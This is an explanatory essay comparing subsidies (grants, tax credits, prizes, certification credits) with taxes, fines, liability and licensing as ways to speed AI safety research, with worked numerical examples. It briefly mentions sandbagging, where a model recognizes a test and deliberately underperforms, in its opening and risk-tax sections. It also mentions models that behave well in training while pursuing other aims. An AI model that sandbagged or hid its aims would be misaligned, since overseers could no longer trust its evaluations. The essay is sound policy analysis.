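# Research grants and other subsidies compared with penalties as ways to speed up AI safety research

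## Rewards, penalties and why safety research is underfunded

AI safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems behave as intended, resist misuse, or stay open to checking and correction. AI companies, universities, charities and government institutes all do some of it, but the standard economic argument is that a market left to itself will supply too little. Governments and donors who want more can use rewards or penalties. A reward is any policy that pays for safety research or for safe conduct, such as a grant or a prize. A penalty is any policy that makes unsafe conduct costly or illegal, such as a fine or a ban. Which to use, or whether to use both, depends on how much technical progress on safety each produces, including whether developers use the findings.

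Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, for example by training a bigger model on more data. Safety research includes designing tests for dangerous skills that stay accurate even when a model recognizes the test and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describe safety research as making AI trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while safety research has to demonstrate what nobody can get it to do. If a system passes 99.9 percent of a safety test, safety researchers focus on the 0.1 percent it failed. Many projects serve both purposes,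 so the two kinds of research can be hard to tell apart.

Safety and capability research also compete for the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) that starts by giving 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. The split is illustrative, but computing time spent on safety can't be used to earn revenue or improve the next model, so the cost of a safety project includes whatever the chips would have earned elsewhere.

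### The tools

The tools enter a developer's decision at different points.

| Tool | How it acts on the decision |
|---|---|
| **Rewards** | |
| Grant | Pays for a research project whatever it finds, so the developer risks less of its own money. |
| Tax credit | Cuts a firm's tax bill in proportion to its spending on qualifying research, and the firm picks the projects. |
| Free computing time | Supplies the chips, so researchers need not buy them or take them from other work. |
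| Prize | Pays whoever reaches a stated result, so the researcher carries the cost of failure. |
| Purchase guarantee | Commits a funder in advance to buy a product that meets a specification, so the developer can count on a customer. |
| **Penalties** | |
| Tax | Puts a price on each unit of an activity, so the developer does less of it or looks for a way round it. |
| Fine | Charges for breaking a rule, so the developer weighs the cost of complying against the fine and the odds of getting caught. |
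| Liability | Makes the developer pay damages to people its system harms, so expected harm becomes a business cost. |
| Licence | Forbids an activity until the developer meets set conditions, so safety work becomes the price of entry. |
| Ban | Takes the activity off the table, so the developer has to stop or do something else. |

Grants, tax credits and computing time are push funding, which supports research regardless of its results. Prizes and purchase guarantees are pull funding, which pays only for a result.

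The tax economists discuss most in this setting is the Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the harm an activity does to others. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, explain that its purpose is to make whoever causes a harm count it as a cost of their own. The tax's effect depends on what the government taxes. In their example of data centres, a tax on electricity use encourages companies to use less electricity, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages steadier demand. By the same logic, a flat tax on computing power would give a developer a reason to use fewer chips but no particular reason to invent a safety technique. To encourage safety techniques, the tax has to fall when the system gets safer.

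*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares a fine and a subsidy in one formal model, in which a company supplies a language model to several competing firms. The fine makes each accident more expensive and the subsidy makes safety training cheaper, and either can raise total spending on safety. The fine reduces profits and may slow the adoption of AI, whereas the subsidy raises profits but requires public money. The subsidy's effect also depends on who receives it. If the client firms already pay for their own safety training, a modest subsidy to the supplier leads them to spend less, and total safety spending does not change. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, but not catastrophes. It also assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, which makes the fine look more effective than it would be with imperfect enforcement.

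### Two market failures

The argument that markets undersupply safety research combines two older ideas. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) combined them for technology that reduces pollution.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, a factory owner has a financial reason not to waste labour and steel, but none to cut the dirt that leaves the chimney, because the owner pays nothing for it.

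In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) apply this to AI using a comparison with cars. (All three worked at OpenAI, an AI developer, when they wrote it.) In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger drivers, who are customers and can buy another make next time, but they also endanger pedestrians, who have no purchase to withhold. Similarly, the person who loses privacy to facial recognition is usually not the system's buyer, and without liability or regulation a company may find that safeguards cost more than they return. Even customers put less pressure on companies than they might, since few of them can judge how safe a complicated AI system is.

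How much AI safety research the market will fund is open to dispute. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks competition already pays for a good deal of it. Language models invent facts, which puts off customers, so a company that fixed this would win business from its rivals. Preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, and the benefit may come too late for a startup under pressure to grow. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, points to a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. Fewer of them answered "much more" when the examples included everyday problems like biased decisions. That fits his view, but the survey measured opinions rather than spending.

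Some of the harm falls on other developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that would all lose their business in a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. With three similar companies, each counts roughly a third of the danger that its own speed adds, a gap Gan calls the hazard externality. A pact among the three could close this gap, but the companies would still ignore losses to everyone else, because those never appear in their accounts.

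The other idea is the knowledge spillover, the benefit others get from a discovery without paying the discoverer. Jaffe and colleagues explain that an innovating firm cannot keep rivals from learning what it has learned, that patents protect it imperfectly, and that competition pushes its prices below the full value of what it sells. The firm gets only a fraction of the total benefit, sometimes a very small one, so it invests less than the total benefit would justify. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the basic point about copyable ideas in 1962. *Position* (2025) applies it to safety research and proposes requiring leading AI companies to release small versions of their models for outsiders to study.

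Safety research looks exposed to this problem, though unevenly. Trout distinguishes refining known methods, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, from exploratory work on systems with mathematical safety guarantees. Companies have done a lot of refinement. He suspects that exploratory work is undersupplied because it needs money up front and produces ideas that rivals can use, though he infers this from the nature of the work and does not measure it. A milder version of the problem can arise even when customers pay for safety work. In Tsoy's model, the supplier negotiates fees separately with each client firm and captures only part of what its safety training is worth to them, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

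Firms can also do too much research, because part of what a firm gains from it is profit taken from competitors. Jaffe and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory but conclude from the evidence that spillovers outweigh it. Their evidence covers research in general, so it does not establish how AI companies divide their budgets. In a race for market share, a company could easily spend too much on capability and too little on safety at the same time.

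Companies have too little incentive to develop a safety technique that protects outsiders and that rivals can copy, because they don't capture the full value of the protection or of the copies. Jaffe and colleagues call technology of this kind "doubly underprovided". They recommend both charging for the harm and supporting the research, but how best to combine the two is a separate question.

### A worked example

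The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer could create a technique that stops AI agents from leaking private data. Developing it would cost $10 million. It would save the developer $4 million in complaints and repairs, spare outsiders $5 million in harm, and be worth $12 million to other developers who copy it. The benefits total $21 million, so society would gain $11 million overall, but the developer would lose $6 million.

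| Policy | Developer's gain | Developer's cost | Does it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 | No |
| Penalty equal to the outside harm | 9 | 10 | No |
| Grant of 6 | 4 | 4 | Yes, it breaks even |
| The same penalty and a grant of 1 | 9 | 9 | Yes, it breaks even |

The penalty raises the developer's gain to 9 because the technique also saves it a charge of 5. This corrects the externality completely, but the project still falls short by 1 because no charge for harm can give the developer any of the 12 that goes to the copiers. A charge of 6 would change the developer's decision, but it would exceed the harm the developer does. Without a penalty, a grant of 6 is enough. With the penalty, a grant of 1 is enough, and the developer pays the 5 that the funder saves.

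If the government instead licensed only agents that use the technique, the developer would compare the cost of 10 with its profit on the entire product, and would pay the 10 if that profit were 50. But the government must already know, or guess correctly, that somebody can invent such a technique.

The example assumes that everyone knows the values, but a real funder may not know whether the developer stands to gain 4 or 11. At 11, the company would have done the work anyway, and the grant would add no research. (Economists use the word additionality for the share of subsidised research that would not have happened without the subsidy.) The example also gives the developer no licence income from the copiers. If they paid it half of their 12, its gain would rise to 10 and it would need no grant. Finally, the example assumes that the copiers adopt the technique. If none did, the benefits would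 total 9 against a cost of 10, so the grant would fund a project that was not worth doing.

### Discovery, adoption and activity

That last assumption hides the differences between three goals that arguments about AI policy tend to confuse: discovering a safety technique, getting developers to adopt it, and reducing the amount of risky activity.

Jaffe and colleagues separate discovery from adoption because each costs money. A firm that wants to use a new technology has to learn about it, buy the equipment and adapt it to its own circumstances. In one programme they describe, the US Department of Energy sent engineers to small and medium-sized companies to recommend, free of charge, energy-saving projects that looked worthwhile. The companies carried out about half of them. An AI developer faces a further obstacle called the safety tax, which is the performance, time or money it gives up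 to make a system safe.

The adoption gap already seems to matter in AI. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. On AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, they judge the science comparatively mature and think the main constraints are standards, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Their field stands to gain from more research money, which makes their claim that research alone is not enough more credible. If a company has left its existing detection method switched off, a grant for a new one would do little, but liability or a licence condition might change what the company does.

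Lawyers and economists who study accidents distinguish how carefully someone drives from how many miles they drive, which is their level of activity. Trout explains the distinction but mostly sets it aside, and often concentrates on care because insurers tend to find care harder to assess. In AI, the level of activity would be the number of powerful models that companies train, how fast they train them and how widely they release them. Rewards mostly don't reduce it. Jaffe and colleagues point out that a subsidy for adopting clean technology gives nobody a reason to use dirty technology less, while a price on emissions does. A subsidy could even increase activity if a safer product finds more buyers. A tax on risky activity or a ban targets the level of activity directly, and may or may not lead companies to take more care.

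The White House Accord on Super Intelligence roughly calls for care without limiting activity. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on September 29, 2026. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model of racing developers, such audits can lower the risk by raising safety effort, but each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

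## The case for paying for safety research

Supporters of rewards want governments to pay for safety work first and write most of the binding rules later. Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, make the fullest case for this in *Racing to Safety* (2026). They write that AI developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe, because developers keep the profits while the public bears the worst risks. The usual remedy would be to charge developers for the risk, but Eyal-Cohen and Arbel think American politics has largely ruled that out, since policymakers believe it would hobble only US firms. They argue that a tax break can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

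*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), a separate essay, uses its title phrase for a family of rewards that includes tax credits, government purchasing and public honours. Arbel doesn't reject penalties. AI Frontiers' page on him lists another essay, in which he supports taxation and a government power to pause AI. *Catalytic Regulation* is about what to do while penalties are unavailable, and what rewards can do that penalties can't.

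### Discovery before rules

Arbel thinks a safety law passed today could bar companies from releasing models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and require them to pay testers to attack a system before release and to use one model to audit another's behaviour. He thinks researchers know too little to write a good standard for anything more. Scores on many safety tests rise whenever a model becomes more capable, so a company can present ordinary progress as safety progress. A law based on such a test might require only what companies were going to do anyway.

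He compares the missing knowledge to the three-point seat belt, which Volvo made standard in its cars in 1959. A law requiring seat belts protects people only as well as the belts do, and he thinks AI doesn't have its three-point belt yet. At least one developer has agreed about the hardest problem, which is controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), its announcement of a new research team, that this would take scientific and technical breakthroughs.

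The argument works well against detailed mandates for problems that nobody has solved, but less well where a method exists and companies don't use it, as Bengio and colleagues found with AI-generated abuse imagery. It also doesn't apply to penalties that make a company pay for the damage its system does without dictating how to prevent it, just as a tax on smoke doesn't specify a filter.

Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, offers another reason to pay for discovery early. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025), he allows that researchers may be unable to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If governments paid for a large, concerted attempt and it failed, they would still learn something they need to know before deciding what to allow. A grant programme can therefore be worth its cost even if it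 produces no usable technique, provided somebody reports the failures.

### Where a rich company's next dollar goes

Arbel accepts that leading AI companies don't lack money, but he thinks the problem is how they divide it. A research director has to decide what a new team of engineers or a new cluster of chips will work on, and a tax credit makes safety research a cheaper choice. His model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases, although many could have afforded the work without it.

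People who say that developers put too little into safety are more confident than the evidence justifies. Fox estimates that the world was spending less than $400 million a year on alignment research in early 2025. He starts from another writer's estimate of $176 million for charities, companies and universities, adds $100 million for government safety institutes, and leaves a generous margin for error. His total is about 0.3 percent of the $131.5 billion that venture capitalists put into AI startups in 2024. That share isn't necessarily too small, because training a large model takes an enormous number of chips and some safety research needs very few. It would be more useful to know what another $10 million of safety research would discover, which the ratio doesn't measure.

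OpenAI's pledge of computing power is more telling because the company set its own target. In the Superalignment announcement, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on controlling superintelligent AI. The new team was to be the main research effort, though OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, after both its leaders resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a *Fortune* investigation, draws on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said it never got close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for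 compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The company later said it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not one team's budget, and the original wording allows that reading.

Arbel writes that OpenAI left the team with only 1 to 2 percent, but he is repeating that number second-hand, and Kahn's article doesn't confirm it. The phrase "1% or 2%" appears there in a hypothetical from a source who complained that nobody had defined how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth.

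Any such percentage also depends on which total is used. If a company's computing power grew tenfold after it made the pledge, 20 percent of the old amount would be 2 percent of the new one. Kahn's sources compared the team's share with the 2023 amount, which is the correct baseline for the pledge. Their account is evidence that the team received much less than was promised, but it doesn't establish exactly how much less.

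This supports Arbel's claim that the problem is allocation, since a company that could raise billions still refused chips to its own safety team. It is less clear whether a tax credit would have changed that decision. The credit covers part of what a project costs on paper, but Gan's work on computing power suggests that a company short of chips also considers what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a safety project needs chips that cost $10 million to run, and the same chips would bring in $30 million serving customers. A 25 percent credit on the $10 million is worth $2.5 million, or about 8 percent of the revenue the company gives up. That might persuade a manager who was already close to approving the project, but probably not one who saw it as a distraction from the next product.

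### Foreign rivals and reluctant legislators

A tax credit or a purchasing preference imposes no compliance costs on developers and doesn't slow them down, so Arbel expects it to survive the objection that safety rules help China. He argues that the case for rewards even gets stronger as the race between countries intensifies, because restrictions become harder to defend politically.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the premise that safety rules weaken a country. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to describe the belief that a country can make itself secure by dismantling safety oversight and winning the AI race, and he argues that national security calls for stronger regulation. If he is right, rewards lose part of their advantage over penalties. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel could reply that their argument requires only that legislators believe rules handicap American firms,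 since legislators who believe this will vote accordingly even if it is false.

Fox makes a similar political case based on public opinion. In a 2024 survey, 75 percent of American adults preferred safe development to racing to build extremely powerful AI, but too few cared enough to make it a political issue. He thinks research funding doesn't need a popular movement, and that both parties can support work against cyberattacks or engineered pandemics.

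He proposes a Global Alignment Fund. The 11 countries with government AI safety institutes would contribute the equivalent of 1 percent of public research spending. Those countries have a combined GDP of about $60 trillion, and he assumes that governments pay for a fifth of all research and development. If research averaged 3 percent of GDP, a figure chosen here for illustration, governments would be spending $360 billion on it. One percent of that is $3.6 billion, or nine times Fox's estimate of current alignment spending. He leaves open whether the fund would build one international laboratory, pay for separate projects, or give companies tax credits.

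The political argument has a poor record so far in the US Congress. In March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, began asking Republicans to put a safety tax credit into that year's budget package. Axios reported that lawmakers would probably accept financial incentives more readily than rules, in which Republicans had almost no interest. In April 2026 Arbel was still proposing that Congress take up a safety credit.

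A bill for research grants hasn't advanced either. Representative Kevin Kiley of California introduced H.R. 6402, titled *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on December 3, 2025. It would direct the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government on science, to set up grants for "safe AI models and safe AI research". The academy would first consult companies, universities and the public on guiding principles. Within a year of the bill becoming law, it would send Congress a detailed plan identifying gaps in existing research and explaining how it would choose projects and judge whether they had succeeded. The bill itself provides no money, so the plan would also include a budget and a funding request, and Congress would have to vote a second time before researchers received any grants.

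The House sent the bill to its science committee the day Kiley introduced it. The American Institute of Physics's page on the bill showed no co-sponsors in February 2026, and PolicySoup's showed no committee activity in July. Kiley's earlier attempt, H.R. 6088 (U.S. Congress, 2023), had a co-sponsor.

Rewards may well provoke less opposition than mandates, but they still need members of Congress to spend time and public money on them, and weaker opposition alone hasn't been enough. The comparison could also change if the November 2026 elections produce a Congress more willing to pass binding rules.

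### From company practice to legal duty

Arbel expects subsidised research to make later penalties work better. Under negligence law, a company that injures someone is liable if it failed to take reasonable care, which courts judge partly by what careful companies in the same business do. Suppose a tax credit pays for a new way of catching dangerous behaviour before release, and the leading developers adopt it. If another company's system then harms someone, the victim's lawyer could ask why that company had not adopted it too. Regulators could also require the same practice, knowing that it works and roughly what it costs.

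Arbel's historical examples show that good practice can come before law, but they don't show that rewards produce it. Volvo adopted its three-point belt nine years before US federal law required seat belts in new cars, and it let competitors use the design. Arbel says Volvo did this because it thought customers would value safety, not because a government paid it. Ford had offered belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge. Drivers did not use three-point belts everywhere until decades later. His other example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry created in response to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to set professional standards.

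Arbel also says that rewards "foreclose nothing", so governments lose little by trying them. Fox favours the same policy, but his essay gives a reason for doubt. He expects AI companies to use a period of low public attention to make themselves hard to regulate later. They can become too important to the economy to restrain, become part of defence and critical infrastructure, or automate their research so far that governments can't keep up. Paying for safety research during that period neither causes nor prevents this. If legislators think a tax credit has dealt with AI safety, they could take longer to pass binding rules.

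### How the 25 percent credit would work

ARI's proposal is the most concrete. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo, offers developers a tax credit of 25 percent on qualifying research. To claim it, a developer has to do three things:

1. Spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before.
2. Publish the findings, with redactions where publication would create a security risk.
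3. Maintain a public policy that explains how it assesses and manages the risks of its models as they become more capable.

Eight areas of research would qualify for the tax credit: governance, security against attack, safety (robustness and fail-safes), bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme with advice from other agencies. The credit would expire after ten years.

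The list of areas is wide enough to include work on privacy and on how people use an AI assistant, which can be ordinary product development. Trout's argument suggests that competition already leads companies to fund much of this work. A wide list also makes it easier to relabel existing or unrelated spending as "safety" to collect the subsidy.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's longer explanation, Haykel calculates the credit as 25 percent of qualifying investment. In his example, a fictional developer called Matrix has $1 billion in pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying investment, so its credit is $10 million. It is unclear whether the 25 percent applies to all qualifying spending or only to the increase over the previous year. It is also unclear whether the $10 million comes off the tax bill, as a tax credit normally does, or off taxable income, because Haykel also describes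 it as a "tax-exempt portion" of income. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, exempting $10 million of income would save Matrix only $2.1 million.

For a lab whose safety spending rises from $100 million to $140 million, the possible readings give very different results.

| What the 25 percent applies to | Result of the formula | Saving if it reduces the tax bill | Saving if it exempts income |
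|---|---|---|---|
| All $140 million | $35 million | $35 million | $7.35 million |
| The $40 million rise | $10 million | $10 million | $2.1 million |

The government could therefore be paying 87.5 percent of the cost of the extra research if the credit applies to all the spending, or about 5 percent if it applies only to the rise. Haykel says the spending requirement exists to reward new investment and not to subsidise existing work, which favours the second reading.

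Each base creates an odd incentive. If the credit covers all spending, a lab that stays at $100 million gets nothing, while one that goes up to $101 million gets $25.25 million. A further million adds only $250,000, so the cheapest strategy is to raise spending slightly every year. If the credit covers only the rise, the lab in the table gets $10 million once and nothing more if it keeps spending $140 million a year, because $140 million becomes its baseline. For a lab whose budget keeps growing, an extra dollar this year earns 25 cents now and takes 25 cents off next year's credit, so the lab gains little more than the use of 25 cents for a year. Congress could avoid this by measuring every year's spending against one fixed starting year.

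Neither version guarantees additionality, since a safety budget may grow simply because everything at AI companies is growing.

The publication rule is the best part of the design. It gives the public access to research it helped fund and lets outsiders check whether the research was worth doing. But rivals can also read what a developer publishes, so a company with a valuable finding might give up the credit to keep the finding secret. An ordinary credit is also no use to a company that makes no profit, since it owes no income tax. Haykel suggests letting such developers take the credit as a cash refund or transfer it to another taxpayer.

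### Paying for safe products and shared inventions

A research credit rewards spending. Arbel's other designs mostly reward having something to show for it.

One proposal is a tax credit for customers. Businesses and individuals who subscribed to a certified AI service would get back, say, 10 percent of the price of each token, the small unit of text by which providers charge. Certification would cover things that customers can't easily judge, such as how well the system resists manipulation, or whether it might behave well in training while pursuing other aims. Because the credit would depend on the product and not on where the developer is based, foreign companies that want American customers would also have a reason to qualify. As a precedent, Arbel cites Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers that redesigned their products to qualify for tax breaks on energy-efficient goods.

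This design is hard to reconcile with the argument that discovery should come first. If nobody knows enough to write a good safety standard, nobody can write good requirements for a certificate either. Arbel's answer is to begin with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. That is a reasonable start, and a mistaken certificate probably does less damage than a mistaken ban, since uncertified companies can still sell. But the government would be vouching for systems whose safety nobody can yet confirm.

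Another proposal, the AI Safety Charter, would use the government's buying power, as the United States did when it bought COVID-19 vaccines in advance. Companies that showed leadership on safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and two co-authors, 2023) uses a theoretical model of a race between developers and finds that helping a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but that helping one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious "can often be harmful".

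Under Arbel's patent proposal, a company that invented a safety technique would have to license it to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and would earn a modest royalty from rivals that copied it. The scheme assumes that inventors can patent safety techniques and can tell when a rival uses one in private. Neither is certain when the technique is a few lines of mathematics in a rival's training run.

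Arbel's cheapest idea is a medal. The White House would honour perhaps three organisations a year for breakthroughs in safety if they published some of their practices or tools, and an independent body would keep a public leaderboard. He cites the Baldrige Award, which has recognised quality in American business since 1987 and carries no cash prize. A government-commissioned analysis estimated its benefits at roughly 820 times its costs. He also cites a workplace safety programme that lets good employers fly a special flag, and whose members have injury rates about half their industry's average. That difference may be due more to who joins than to the flag, since careful employers are the most likely to qualify. Arbel thinks companies can't easily fake prestige, but a leaderboard based on tests that track general capability would honour the company with the most capable model.

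Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also include a penalty, which they call recapture. The government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects. If the rule covered only the safety credit, a lab could lose no more than it had claimed, so the rule would not deter labs that had never claimed the credit. Extending it to ordinary research tax breaks would threaten far more companies with far larger losses. An earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), also included tax surcharges on AI that endangers the public.

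### Paying the firms that create the risk

The most common objection to subsidizing safety research is that rich companies don't need the money. Arbel replies that a subsidy changes the relative price of safety work. This is sound economics, but the subsidy has to be large enough for companies to notice. He weakens his reply a little by arguing that companies would be irrational to construct elaborate schemes for diverting "modest safety subsidies" into capability research, since they already have all the reason they need to invest in capability. If the sums are too small to be worth cheating for, they may also be too small to redirect a team of engineers. A subsidy is most likely to matter within a safety team's own budget, where a few million dollars could decide whether a project goes ahead.

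Subsidies also face a moral objection, that the public shouldn't pay companies to stop endangering it. In *Taxes versus subsidies*, a chapter on pollution policy, Baumol and Oates (1988) compare a polluter asking for aid to a robber who asks his victims to pay for him to give up crime. They accept that some polluters deserve sympathy, such as the owner of a factory built far from town and later surrounded by houses, but they think writers give such cases too much weight. AI developers don't seem to be in that owner's position, since they mostly know about the risks before they build.

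Whether the complaint applies depends on what the money buys. Heutel, in *Subsidies*, points out that a research subsidy for clean technology addresses both the pollution and the knowledge spillover. The comparison with the robber is fair when a developer only fixes its own product, but when it publishes a technique that its rivals can use, the public is paying for a benefit that the developer would otherwise have given away. This is another reason to keep ARI's publication rule.

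The economic objection to subsidies is that they attract more firms. Cropper and Oates (1992), in *Environmental Economics*, compare charging a factory 10 cents for every pound of sulphur it emits with paying it 10 cents for every pound it cuts. Either way, emitting one more pound leaves the factory 10 cents worse off, so it has the same reason to clean up. But the subsidy raises profits, which draws more factories into the industry over time, while the tax lowers profits and drives some out. As a result, total pollution can rise under the subsidy.

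For example, suppose ten factories emit 100 tonnes each, or 1,000 tonnes in all. A subsidy leads each factory to cut its emissions to 60 tonnes, so the total falls to 600. If the extra profit then attracts seven more factories that also emit 60 tonnes each, the total rises to 1,020 tonnes, which is more than before the subsidy even though each factory pollutes less.

For AI, the danger depends on how the subsidy is designed. Grants to universities don't raise developers' profits, so they don't encourage anyone to start an AI company. A research credit of $10 million raises profits slightly, but it is unlikely to bring a new competitor into a business that needs vast numbers of chips. The customer credit is more worrying, because it makes AI cheaper to use. Suppose certification makes each use 5 percent less likely to cause an accident, and the lower price increases total use by 10 percent.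 Accidents would then rise by about 4.5 percent. Accidents could fall instead if the credit mostly moved customers from dangerous systems to certified ones, so the result depends on how much of the added use of certified systems is new.

Cropper and Oates describe a scheme by Gene Mumy that keeps a subsidy without attracting new firms. Each existing firm has a baseline, pays a tax on emissions above it and receives a subsidy for going below it. A new firm's baseline is zero, so it pays tax on everything it emits. Applying this to AI would require a unit of risk that inspectors could measure as reliably as a pound of sulphur, which nobody has.

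## The case for taxes, liability and fines

People who favour penalties think that a company should pay for the danger it creates, and that the public shouldn't have to pay it to reduce that danger. A developer that expects to pay for harm has its own reason to look for safeguards, and no official has to decide which research projects deserve money.

A penalty also covers every developer within a government's reach at once. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode recorded in June 2026, Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at a US think tank, argues that no single lab can change the outcome by being careful. He says AI would keep progressing even if Google dropped out of the race tomorrow. He thinks only a government can slow down all the competitors, and that it would probably take two, the United States and China.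 If only one of them imposed a penalty, the other's companies could carry on.

Another reason economists like penalties is that each company can look for its own cheapest way to comply. Suppose two labs each create ten units of risk. Lab A can remove a unit for $1 million, and Lab B for $4 million. If the government orders each lab to remove five units, the work costs $25 million. If it charges $2 million a unit, Lab A removes all ten units for $10 million, and Lab B removes none and pays $20 million to the treasury. Both policies remove ten units, but the work costs $15 million less under the charge. That is a good bargain if a unit of risk does the same damage wherever it occurs, but a bad one if Lab B's ten units are a chance of a disaster that nobody would accept at any price.

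A tax raises money that a government could spend on research, while a fine that works raises almost none because companies obey the rule to avoid paying. Yale law professor Amy Kapczynski treats this as an advantage of fines in the blog post *Innovation Sticks* (Kapczynski, 2014), because the public pays for a reward every time it succeeds.

### Getting a known technique into use

Penalties have their clearest advantage after someone has made the discovery. Suppose a university team publishes a way for a second model to check every action an AI agent takes. Anyone can use it for free, but it slows the agent down. A developer that adopts it would lose $30 million a year as customers switch to faster rivals, save $5 million in complaints, and spare outsiders $50 million in harm. (These numbers are invented.) The developer is $25 million better off not adopting it.

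Another research grant wouldn't change that decision, because the technique already exists and is free. A charge equal to the outside harm would change it, turning the developer's $25 million loss into a $25 million gain. If the charge applies to rivals too, they also adopt the technique, and customers no longer have a faster agent to switch to. Once every agent is slower, perhaps only $8 million of business disappears, leaving each developer $3 million worse off than before instead of $25 million.

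A subsidy could also get the technique adopted, but the government would have to offer each developer about $25 million a year for as long as it wanted the checks to continue. Volvo's seat belt shows how slowly a good technique can spread without a law, even when competitors are free to copy it.

Penalties can also encourage discovery by creating customers for it. In *Regulation and Innovation*, Yafit Lev-Aretz and Katherine Strandburg question the common claim that regulation stifles useful invention. They explain that regulators traditionally try to close the gap between what the market demands and what would be best for society. In the example, nobody would pay for a faster version of the check while skipping it is free. Once skipping it costs $50 million, developers have a reason to buy a faster version and a startup has a reason to invent one.

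### A tax on risk

A government could tax AI labs on the risk they create, much as it might tax pollution. Any such measure faces a political problem that Mallaby and Sebastian Elbaum of the Council on Foreign Relations described in *The AI Trilemma* (*Foreign Affairs*, February 2026). American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, reassure an anxious public and keep innovation going, and these goals partly conflict. A tax is an obvious candidate because it lets development continue but makes labs pay for the risk.

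A flat tax on computing power would do little for safety research, but a tax on each model's risk would encourage it. Suppose inspectors scored each model's risk from 0 to 10 and labs owed $20 million a point. A lab with a score of 8 would owe $160 million, so it would pay up to $60 million for a technique that brought the score down to 5. It would save another $20 million for each further point, whereas a rule that only required a score of 5 would give it no reason to go further.

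Because the tax depends on a score, a lab would pay the same $60 million for a way to fool the inspectors' test as for a way to make the model safer, and fooling the test may well be easier. Researchers already worry about models that recognize a test and deliberately underperform, and the tax would reward a developer for not investigating that problem too closely. For now, a risk tax would probably have to be limited to a few things inspectors can check, such as whether a lab secures its models against theft, so it would mainly encourage research on those.

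In the podcast, Mallaby himself proposed a form of regulation closer to a licence than to a tax. A federal authority would test frontier models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and block any that gave advice on building a bioweapon or carrying out a cyberattack. He thinks the government could enforce this because companies train these models on huge clusters of chips that are hard to hide. That would also make a tax easier to collect, but the number of chips a company has doesn't measure how dangerous its model is.

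### Weil's liability scheme

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would rely heavily on tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. This approach doesn't require the government to know in advance how to make AI safe, because a court can make the developer pay after something goes wrong. Weil's research has mostly been on climate policy, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), and charging for harm to third parties is a familiar idea in that field.

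Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think the courts should have a smaller role, with tort law mostly filling gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers put other people at risk.

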